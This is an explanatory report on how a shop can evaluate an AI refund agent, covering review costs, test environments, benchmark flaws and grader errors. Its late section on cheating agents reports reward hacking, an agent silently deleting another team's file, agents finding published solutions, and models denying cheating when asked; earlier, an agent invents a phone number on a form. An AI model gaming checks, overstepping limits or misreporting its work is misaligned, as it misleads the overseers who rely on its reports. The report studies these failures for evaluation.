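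Whether the shop should pay for review depends on what errors cost. Say a serious error costs $40 on average, a review costs $1.50 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. At an error rate $q$, reviewing a request saves $0.8 \times 40 \times q$ dollars on average, so review pays once

$$q > \frac{1.50}{0.8 \times 40} \approx 4.7\%$$

At a 3% error rate, the agent makes 60 errors a month, which cost $2,400. Reviewing all 2,000 requests would cost $3,000 and still let 12 errors through, for a total of $3,480. At 8%, errors cost $6,400 a month without review, while review brings the total down to $4,280.

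The shop can refine this calculation by including the cost of redoing rejected refunds. If staff spend $6 redoing each refund that a reviewer rejects, a caught error saves $34 instead of $40, and the break-even error rate rises to 5.5%. The shop can also calculate a separate rate for each group of requests. Review pays above an error rate of about 19% where an error costs $10, but above only about 2% where it costs $90, so the shop has reason to review expensive orders and skip review for cheap ones. This calculation doesn't apply to severe failures, which have their own limit regardless of what the average request costs.

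The 80% is the least certain number here, because reviewers who trust the agent check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine financial figures each. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. No wrong figure got through when the reviewer knew the true error rate. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The experiment used one model and isn't direct evidence about people, but it would matter to a shop that had a second model check the first.

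The Forum expects human reviewers to have related problems, including fatigue and a tendency to defer to the machine. If the refund reviewers' catch rate fell to 40%, review would pay for itself only above a 9.4% error rate, and the shop could be spending $3,000 a month on review that catches too few errors to cover its cost. The shop can measure the catch rate by slipping refunds it knows are wrong into the review queue. The Forum suggests running such exercises regularly and rotating the reviewers.

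The shop also needs evidence before it drops review. By Lijo's rule, it must check 63 requests in a row without finding an error before it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.7%. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would still fail this test 72% of the time. A sample of 200 requests with at most four errors supports the same conclusion, and the same agent would pass that test about 63% of the time. Both tests assume that the sample resembles the requests the agent will get.

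### Cost per accepted result

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds 90% of the time, a correct result costs 5.6 cents on average. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of checking which attempt was correct. That may suit a maths problem with a known answer, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer can less easily discard the attempt and try again.

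If a person reviews every result and staff redo the rejected ones, every request ends in an accepted result, and the average cost is

$$K = a + r + (1 - s)h$$

where $a$ is the cost of the agent's attempt, $r$ the cost of the review, $s$ the share of results the reviewer accepts and $h$ the cost of having staff do the work. *GDPval* uses this formula, with dramatic results. Judged by usage fees alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the human experts, whose work cost $361 per task on average. After the researchers added $86 for an expert's review and the cost of redoing the work that fell short, it was only 1.18 times cheaper. If the expert instead kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough, it was 1.63 times cheaper.

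These figures are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the researchers counted a full redo whenever the model's work failed to beat the expert's, even though much of that work was usable. But they also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Suppose the refund agent's error rate is 10% and reviewers catch 80% of errors without rejecting any correct refunds. They then accept 92% of results, and $K$ is $0.05 + 1.50 + 0.08 \times 6$, or $2.03. The accepted results include the errors that reviewers miss, which occur on 2% of requests. At $40 each, these errors add another 80 cents, so the full cost is $2.83 per request.

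### Choosing what to compare the agent with

The shop's current employees cost $6 per request, but they also make mistakes. If they get 3% of requests wrong, the full cost is $7.20 per request. The shop has to measure their error rate the same way it measures the agent's. Lijo recommends having someone check finished work from both the employees and the agent without knowing who produced it.

The comparison should also include time and errors. Lijo reworks an experiment in which consultants attempted a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% of them got the right answer. Those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. If the agent is faster than staff but makes more errors, the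 shop can calculate the same figure for refunds by dividing the time saved per request by the increase in the error rate.

*Existing software.* The Forum advises using an agent only where people can define success without specifying every step. Many refunds don't meet that condition, because a web form and a few rules could settle a request with one matching order, a recent delivery and a standard reason. Suppose such a program could handle 1,200 of the 2,000 monthly requests, and the agent's error rate is 1% on those and 8.5% on the other 800. Its overall error rate is then 4%, which is below the break-even rate for review. But the agent is only needed for the 800, where its error rate is well above break-even.

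Sometimes nobody does the work now. If the shop doesn't answer messages at night, then without the agent, customers wait until morning. The agent has no human error rate to beat in this case, but any harm it does is new. A customer wrongly refused at 2 a.m. may be worse off than if they had waited until nine for a correct answer.

### Fixing the thresholds before the results arrive

The World Economic Forum's white paper puts acceptance thresholds in the first step of a risk assessment, before anyone has listed or analysed the risks. It gives no numbers and calls setting clear thresholds a central challenge. In the later playbook, people who know the work decide what acceptable performance looks like, and those responsible for risk and compliance approve it. The person accountable for the deployment and the person accountable for its risks both sign off before implementation starts.

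At the shop, the head of customer service could propose the limits and the finance manager could approve them. The company selling the agent should explain its known weaknesses, but it has an obvious interest in a low pass mark and shouldn't set one. A first set of limits for refunds without review might be at most four serious errors in 200 test requests, no severe failures, and a full cost below the $7.20 for staff. (The shop will also want limits on how much results vary between repeated runs.)

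The date matters because excuses are easy to find once the results are in. If the agent makes six serious errors, someone will argue that two of the requests were unfair, and they may be right. In Lijo's experiment, the hypotheses, design and analysis code were frozen after a pilot on separate material and before the main run. When a fault in the look-up tool came to light, Lijo fixed it and reran the 23 affected trials. The shop can likewise repair a broken test and rerun it without changing the pass mark.

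Copying a pass mark from a benchmark skips this work, and the result can be badly wrong. If the best agents score 85% on a public customer-service test (the invented figure from before) and the shop makes that its requirement, it would allow 300 errors a month, costing $12,000, while the current staff make 60. The benchmark may also contain faults. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A copied pass mark can also be too strict. An agent that drafts replies for staff to edit might save time even if a third of its drafts are unusable, as long as staff can spot the bad ones at a glance.

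## Building test tasks and environments that resemble the real work

Once the shop has a job description and pass marks, it needs requests for the refund agent to work on and a safe place to run it. The shop has four main options, listed from least to most realistic.

| Test | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed past cases | An export of old requests and a few cents per run | Misread policy, trouble with real customers' wording | Anything that depends on a customer's reply |
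| Simulated service with a simulated customer | Weeks to build, little to repeat | Bad questions, wrong tool calls, giving in to pressure | Quirks of the shop's own software and of real people |
| Copy of the shop's systems | Engineers' time to build it and keep it current | Confusing records, missing permissions, clumsy screens | Banks, couriers and other outsiders |
| Real task in the open world | Staff attention, real money, real consequences | Problems nobody thought to build in | How often each problem occurs |

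Starting with the cheap tests makes sense. An agent that misreads the 30-day rule will probably misread it in any environment, and a replay shows the error for a few cents.

### Replaying old requests

The shop has thousands of old requests and a record of what its staff decided on them. In a replay, the agent gets an old request, the policy and the order records, and a tester compares the agent's decision with the staff's. Real customers wrote the requests, so they contain misspellings, missing order numbers and other complications that a test designer might not invent.

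The shop has to restore its records to their state when the request arrived. If the database already shows the refund that staff paid in March, the agent can copy the answer. The recorded decisions also contain mistakes. If staff get 3% of requests wrong, a flawless agent would disagree with them about six times in 200 cases, which is more than the four errors the shop's pass mark allows. Someone therefore has to review each disagreement before counting it against the agent. Even then, the comparison misses cases where the agent repeats an employee's mistake.

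A replay also stops working once the agent does something the employee didn't. If the agent asks the customer for a photo that the employee never requested, the record contains no reply. A person or a program then has to play the customer to test what the agent would do with the photo.

### How τ-bench simulates a service desk

τ-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, has become the usual model for this kind of test. Its retail half works as follows:

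1. Policy: the agent gets a written set of rules. For example, it must verify who the customer is, and it must describe any change to an order and get a clear "yes" before making it.
2. Database: structured files hold invented customers, products and orders. Every run starts from a fresh copy.
3. Tools: the agent can look up records and change them, for instance by returning an item. The tools enforce some of the rules themselves, while others exist only in the policy, so the agent is able to break them.
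4. Simulated customer: a second language model gets a hidden card with the customer's identity, what they want and how they behave. The agent has to find these things out by talking to the customer.
5. Conversation: the agent sends messages and calls tools until the customer ends the exchange or the run reaches a limit.
6. Target end state: the designers wrote each card so that the policy allows only one outcome. A program compares the database the agent left behind with the one it should have left, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

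A card for the shop might describe a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, who doesn't have the order number at hand and mentions the older kettle only when asked. In the target state, the $64 order has a refund, the $89 order is unchanged and the ticket is closed. The agent can reach that state in any way, so the tester doesn't have to script the conversation. But a mistake in the target state will fail an agent that did everything right. Repeating each task also measures pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed.

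Sierra has since extended the benchmark. τ²-bench (2025) adds a telecom help desk where the customer also has tools, such as the settings on a phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. τ³-bench (2026) adds voice conversations and a bank whose rules the agent has to find in a large collection of documents. A vendor that quotes a "τ-bench score" should say which version and domain it used. The retail tasks are closest to the shop's refunds.

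### When the simulated customer makes mistakes

A model that plays a customer can depart from its role card. It may volunteer the order number in its first message, invent a delivery date, drop its original request or accept a refusal that a real customer would dispute. Some of these faults make the agent's job easier while others make it impossible, and these effects don't reliably cancel out.

They matter most when the pass mark is strict. If the customer departs from its card in 5% of runs and each of those runs ends in a wrong result, a perfect agent would record about ten errors in 200 and fail the shop's test. The shop should discard such runs and repeat them. Whoever decides which runs to discard shouldn't know whether the agent passed, because they might be tempted to discard the failures and keep the lucky successes.

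Giving the simulated user less freedom helps. In τ²-bench, the telecom customer's tools and the state of the phone limit what the customer can truthfully report. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop jobs by XLANG Lab and collaborators, uses a simulated user that is given only a fixed set of facts about the task to answer from.

The model that plays the customer is also part of the test's setup. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the same benchmark with one configuration of Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the model-based part of the grader. In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and helped with grading, and was also one of the agents tested. A model may find its own phrasing unusually easy to understand, and a grader may miss the same errors as the agent. The effect here is probably small, since only six of the 108 tasks test whether the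 agent asks the user for help, and a model decides less than 12% of the total score. In a refund test, the customer takes part in every run, so the shop should use a different model for the customer than for the agent, and repeat some cases with a third model as the customer.

### Rebuilding the software people use

τ-bench gives the agent a tidy set of tools. Employees work with browser tabs, PDFs and old web portals, and some agents have to use these as well. *OSWORLD 2.0* puts the agent on a real desktop with ordinary applications. The researchers rebuilt 31 web services, among them email, banking and team chat, and ran them on their own servers, because live websites change their layout, block bots and can't be reset after a run.

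One of the 108 tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amounts in disorganized receipts, match them to bank charges and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. The evidence also contains a contradiction that only the user can resolve. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average.

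The researchers got about 90% of their tasks from a small team of trained annotators, who studied the software and wrote up workflows from their own work, online tutorials and forum discussions. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but took too much effort to do at scale. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. Language models generated plenty of tasks, but these often had unrealistic files, strung unrelated steps together or could be passed without doing the work. The shop has an advantage in finding tasks because it can ask its own experienced refund staff.

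In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. It scored 54.8% when given credit for each correct part of a result. Running it once on the whole benchmark cost about $7,800. In the researchers' breakdown by task length, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person over 163 minutes. The agents could mostly operate the software, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check.

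A copy of real systems can also reveal damage outside the task. One agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of free space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

Scores have risen a lot since June, though it's hard to say exactly how much. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% on the benchmark's August version. Anthropic reported those numbers after modifying some tasks and the grading. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, but this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. The comparable June figure is therefore 54.8%, and comparing the 72.6% with the 20.6% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

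For an adopter, the strict score is usually more useful than the partial score, because someone has to correct work that is only partly right, such as an expense claim with the wrong total. According to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building agents, Claude Fable 5 had a partial score of 72.9% and a strict score of 36.1%. On the Steel.dev leaderboard, an agent from the company Simular has almost the same partial score, 73.0%, but completed only 28.25% of the tasks. The settings may have differed, but agents with similar partial scores can still leave quite different amounts of work unfinished.

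### Benchmarks built from office projects

*APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts create a "world", a project scenario inspired by their own work, and then write tasks for the agent to do inside it. Because the tasks share a project, the agent has to find the relevant document among many irrelevant ones, as a new colleague would.

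In June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported first-attempt scores of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0% for Claude Fable 5. The margins of error were about four points each, so it is uncertain which model did better. They differed more clearly in effort, with Fable 5 using 70% fewer tokens and averaging 23 steps, compared with 59 for Gemini.

The data company Snorkel AI publishes more recent results for two other benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a set of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 46.9% and Qwen 4 46.7%. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate is only 15.8%, or about 16 of the 101 tasks. OpenAI's Astra achieved this in the Codex harness, but in ChatGPT it passed 7.9%, or about eight tasks. These scores are of little use in predicting how well an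 agent would handle the shop's refunds.

The methods transfer better. The shop can build its own test environment around its copied order database and dummy payment system. It should keep the awkward parts of its records, such as duplicate customer accounts and half-empty fields, because cleaning them up would remove the problems it wants to find. It can also change things during a run, for example by having the courier report, after the agent has checked the order, that the kettle is on its way back to the warehouse. The main ongoing work is keeping the environment up to date. If the real payment system changes in May and the copy doesn't, a June test will still use the old version.

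### One app in the App Store

Simulations contain only the difficulties their designers thought of. Kapoor and colleagues argue for adding "open-world evaluations", which give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental, and the evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs. The category is loosely defined, since their examples include some experiments that took place in a sandbox as well as Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office.

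In the first test of the CRUX project, an agent had to publish an iPhone app. The app could be simple because the test focused more on the rest of the publishing process: signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and had its own Mac and email account. Setup took about eight hours of staff time, and two dry runs exposed faults in the harness before the real attempt.

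The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. It then checked the app's status every five minutes for ten days, until Apple approved it. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Checking less often would have saved most of the rest. Partway through, the agent itself cut the cost of waiting from $35 an hour to $3 by working from shorter notes.

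The agent made two errors. It couldn't find the login details the researchers had given it, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the fake number only when they later reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that it was being tested, which may be why it made up the number.

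People intervened five times, though the result is often summed up as one intervention. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the other four to Apple's own requirements, such as approving a login on a second device, or to flaws in their setup, such as a harness crash. Excluding those four is fair when measuring what the model can do, but an adopter would have to pay someone to handle all five.

The shop can also run a small open-world test of its own. An employee orders a kettle with company money, reports it as cracked and goes through the live system like any customer. This could show that the bank holds the refund for a fraud check or that the confirmation lands in the spam folder, neither of which would happen in a copy of the system.

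### Research that the original authors graded

The CRUX team's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026), used a much harder task. For each of two unpublished machine learning papers, an agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the paper's central question and write a paper of its own. The original authors helped set the budgets and graded the result as they would a submission to a leading conference. Since neither paper was public, the agent could not have looked up the findings.

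Ordinary blind review would have avoided some bias, but it's a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

Both of the agents' papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing, and one called the methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". They were impressed by the literature reviews and by how well the agents ran hundreds of hours of computation. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five habits:

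- Judgment: the agents based broad conclusions on small or artificial data sets.
- Creativity: when an AI reviewer criticised a draft, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study.
- Backtracking: they fixed individual experiments but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- Resources: both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
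- Instructions: they gradually lost track of explicit rules, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The OpenClaw harness could have caused some of this, because it had a bug that crashed sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The researchers therefore repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same failures. This agent also managed its resources badly, but in the opposite way: it spent its whole budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

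There are good reasons to be careful with the result. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have come out since July.

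### Does a single task prove anything?

Statistically, it is fair to call all of this anecdotal. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so at 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%.

The number of test runs needed depends on the claim. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether app stores should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions. A single success is a reason to prepare, because a spammer can submit thousands of apps and doesn't care if most fail. But a shop that needs to know whether its agent gets at least 95% of refunds right can't establish that from a single run.

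The July study's conclusion has weaker support because it suggests that agents *can't* do something, and a few failed runs are poor evidence for that on their own. *ResearchGym* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. In this benchmark of research tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 improved on existing methods in only one of 15 evaluations, yet in one run it beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted.

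*ResearchGym* also supports the July study's diagnosis, independently describing agents that are impatient, manage time badly and put too much trust in weak hypotheses. A long single run is most useful for this kind of diagnosis because it contains hundreds of decisions, and the logs show how things went wrong even if they can't show how often. Kirgis and colleagues admit that reading logs leaves room for bias, since people more readily notice the failures they expect. As a partial check, their team recorded its predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

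An adopter can combine the two kinds of evidence by turning each surprise into a set of ordinary tests. After the agent invented a phone number, for instance, the shop could write 20 cases in which the agent lacks a detail it needs and count how often it makes one up.

### A test set for the refund agent

The shop needs one set of cases to measure how the agent handles the usual mix of requests and another to test it on rare problems. The first set, used for the pass mark of at most four errors in 200, must be a random sample of recent requests, since only a random sample shows how the agent will do on that mix. But a random sample can easily miss rare problems. If one request in 500 involves a customer who missed the deadline because of a hospital stay, a sample of 200 has only a 33% chance of including one.

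The second set, for finding faults, therefore contains far more difficult cases than real life does. A first version might have 200 (all numbers invented):

- 50 routine cases: one matching order, a delivery last week and a clear photo of the crack.
- 100 awkward cases: two similar kettles, a refund of $101, an earlier partial refund, or a customer who asks for an exchange halfway through.
- 50 cases the agent should refuse or pass to staff: a delivery 31 days ago, a photo taken from the web, a request for someone else's address, or a customer who claims to be the manager and orders an exception.

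An agent that refuses everyone would pass many of the cases in the last group. Each case should therefore be paired with a nearly identical case that has the opposite answer, such as one where the delivery was 29 days ago.

The raw error rate on this set says little about normal operation. To estimate that, the shop weights each group by its share of real requests:

$$\hat{q} = \sum_h W_h e_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of group $h$ among real requests and $e_h$ the agent's error rate in that group. Suppose 60% of requests are routine, 30% are awkward and 10% call for a refusal or a handover. If the agent makes one, seven and four errors in the three groups, its raw error rate is 6%, but the weighted rate is $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 4.1\%$. The raw figure is above the 4.7% at which human review pays for itself and the weighted one is below it. With a standard error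 of about 1.5 points, though, the weighted figure can't settle the matter, so the decision should rest on the random sample.

*Checking that the cases are solvable.* Before *OSWORLD 2.0* came out, two people independently completed each task, and then several agents attempted it. The researchers revised or removed tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. They also looked for ways to pass without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops, a driving route would also pass.

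Two employees at the shop can do the same with each refund case, using only the information and tools the agent will have. If they disagree about the hospital case, the policy is unclear, and the shop should clarify it before blaming an agent. The shop can also run two or three different agents on each case, which takes little extra effort. A case that all of them fail is either very hard or broken.

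Each time the developer studies a failure and adjusts the agent's instructions, the agent gets better at those cases, and perhaps only at those. The developer can have the fault-finding set, but shouldn't see the random sample. According to Snorkel AI, Agents' Last Exam uses private tasks for its official leaderboard and moves some of them into the public set about every six months, while older public tasks retire. The shop gets 2,000 new requests a month, so it can be stricter and draw a fresh random sample for every release decision, then move the used cases to the fault-finding set.

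*Protecting customers.* Refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, as the hospital case does. The shop should replace these consistently before any case reaches the agent's developer or a model provider. If the name changes in the message but not in the order record, the agent will rightly refuse to verify the customer, and a tester may count that as an error. *OSWORLD 2.0* keeps names, dates and amounts consistent across all of a task's files for the same reason. Moving every date in a case by the same number of days hides when the purchase happened without changing whether it falls within the 30-day rule. Photos may show a face or an address label, so someone has to look at each one.

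## Judging whether the task was done

When the refund agent has worked through its 200 test cases, a grader has to decide which runs succeeded. The shop can compare the database with an answer key, run automated tests, ask an experienced employee or have a second model read the trace. Each of these graders sometimes rejects good work, which may lead the shop to give up a useful agent, and sometimes accepts bad work, which may lead it to release a faulty one.

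| Grader | What it examines | Accepts wrongly | Rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Databases, files and accounts after the run | Inaction, where the right outcome was no change; damage in places the check doesn't cover | Correct work, where the answer key is wrong or allows only one of two valid outcomes |
| Automated tests | Whether the code or file the agent produced works | Incomplete work that the tests don't exercise | Valid solutions that differ in a detail the task never specified |
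| Expert review | The work itself, sometimes with the trace | Errors that a tired or trusting reviewer overlooks | Sound work that doesn't suit the reviewer's taste |
| Model as judge | Whatever text the tester supplies | Fluent, confident wrong answers | Correct work in an unfamiliar form |

For refunds, the end-state check serves most of the purposes that automated tests serve for code. Much of the evidence about faulty graders comes from coding, because programmers already had tests to grade with.

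### End-state checks and their answer keys

An end-state check catches an agent that falsely reports paying a refund, but it has trouble when the right outcome is no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing and still passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on τ-bench. In many airline tasks the policy requires a refusal, so an untouched database matches the answer key. Some tasks also require specific text in the reply, and an agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, points out that the do-nothing agent beat o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

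The shop can run a do-nothing agent on its own cases for almost no money. That agent's score is the baseline, and a real agent's score means little unless it is well above that baseline. The shop can also tighten the check by requiring that the customer received a message giving the correct reason for the refusal.

A wrong answer key does more damage because the check repeats the error every time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard, which covers all 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench, including the 24 faulty ones, the highest accuracy is 58.8%. Princeton reports 83.1% for the 26 sound tasks alone. Faulty grading may not explain the whole difference, since the excluded tasks may also have been harder. Still, anyone who read the lower figure would have concluded that the best agent failed about four requests in ten.

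Some of the faulty keys contain wrong passenger details, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible. The worst keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Sierra has since repaired much of this. According to the software company Future AGI, τ³-bench contains more than 75 task fixes, and the original version now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

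A model can help find bad keys. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the researchers gave model judges the instructions, the trace, the agent's answer and the key for each airline run, but not the official verdict, and asked whether the run should count as correct. The shop could do this for all 200 cases and have an employee review each one where the judge's verdict differs from the one based on the key. It should include the runs that passed, since a wrong key can also cause a pass.

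Sometimes the answer key is right but the grader misreads the agent's output. Kapoor and colleagues found a run in which Claude Opus 4 tried to withhold an answer it was unsure of, but the benchmark treated the output as an answer.

### Tests that are too strict or too lax

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which led it to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark, shows how much work it takes to check a set of tests. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

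Some tasks rejected valid work, either because overly strict tests demanded a specific implementation that the task never mentioned or because underspecified instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. Other tasks had tests with low coverage, which let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based review. An adopter that uses a model to look for faults in its tests should therefore expect it to miss some that let bad work through.

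By then the best pass rate was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes probably came from incomplete fixes. Others may have come from lucky guesses at an unstated requirement, or from solutions the model had seen in training.

Estimates of such error rates have not held up well. Epoch AI was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that OpenAI later found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. OpenAI audited only part of the benchmark, so its figure may not hold for the whole, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's confidence. Flaws can also change how agents rank, and Kang reports that repairing errors in SWE-bench Verified changed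 24% of the rankings.

### What maintainers would accept

Even sound tests show only that code works on the cases they cover. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how far maintainers' standards differ from the tests' on SWE-bench Verified.

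The reviewers were four active maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) from five models: three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave a reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

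Maintainers are inconsistent graders too. METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR then treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

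The adjustment assumes that reviewers are equally inconsistent with human and AI patches. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that raised the 68%, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches over fussy points of style, but they also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't resolve the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automatic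 scores.

The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 reported problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. Tests that reject valid fixes had already been screened out of SWE-bench Verified, so other benchmarks may make this error more often.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches, because its study had several limitations. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that usually run on every new patch, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and a single harness. METR also thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

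The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but it calls this evidence weak. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The current gap could be larger or smaller than 24 points.

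A refund can fail in the same way. The agent pays $64 to the right customer and closes the ticket, but sends her a message blaming her for the cracked kettle. The run passes the end-state check because the database is correct, even though an experienced employee would not have sent the message.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the work, or by doing it in a way that nobody would approve, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1%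 for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that checked only the amount of free space would have passed the run.

Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models isn't settled. But the difference between 1% and 50% is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret so that models can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for others to check.

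Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on how hard someone looks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited every trace. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the runs in which the agent cheated, for example by searching for a published solution. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier search by CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the benchmark Cybench. CAISI built a tool to look for cheating in its old transcripts, and people confirmed each case the tool flagged, but CAISI warns that the search may have missed others. The two figures also measure different things, since CAISI's is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's concerns the passes.

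Instructions against cheating help, but evaluators can't rely on them. With the strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate in Dreadnode's test fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, however, an instruction against cheating increased it. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked.

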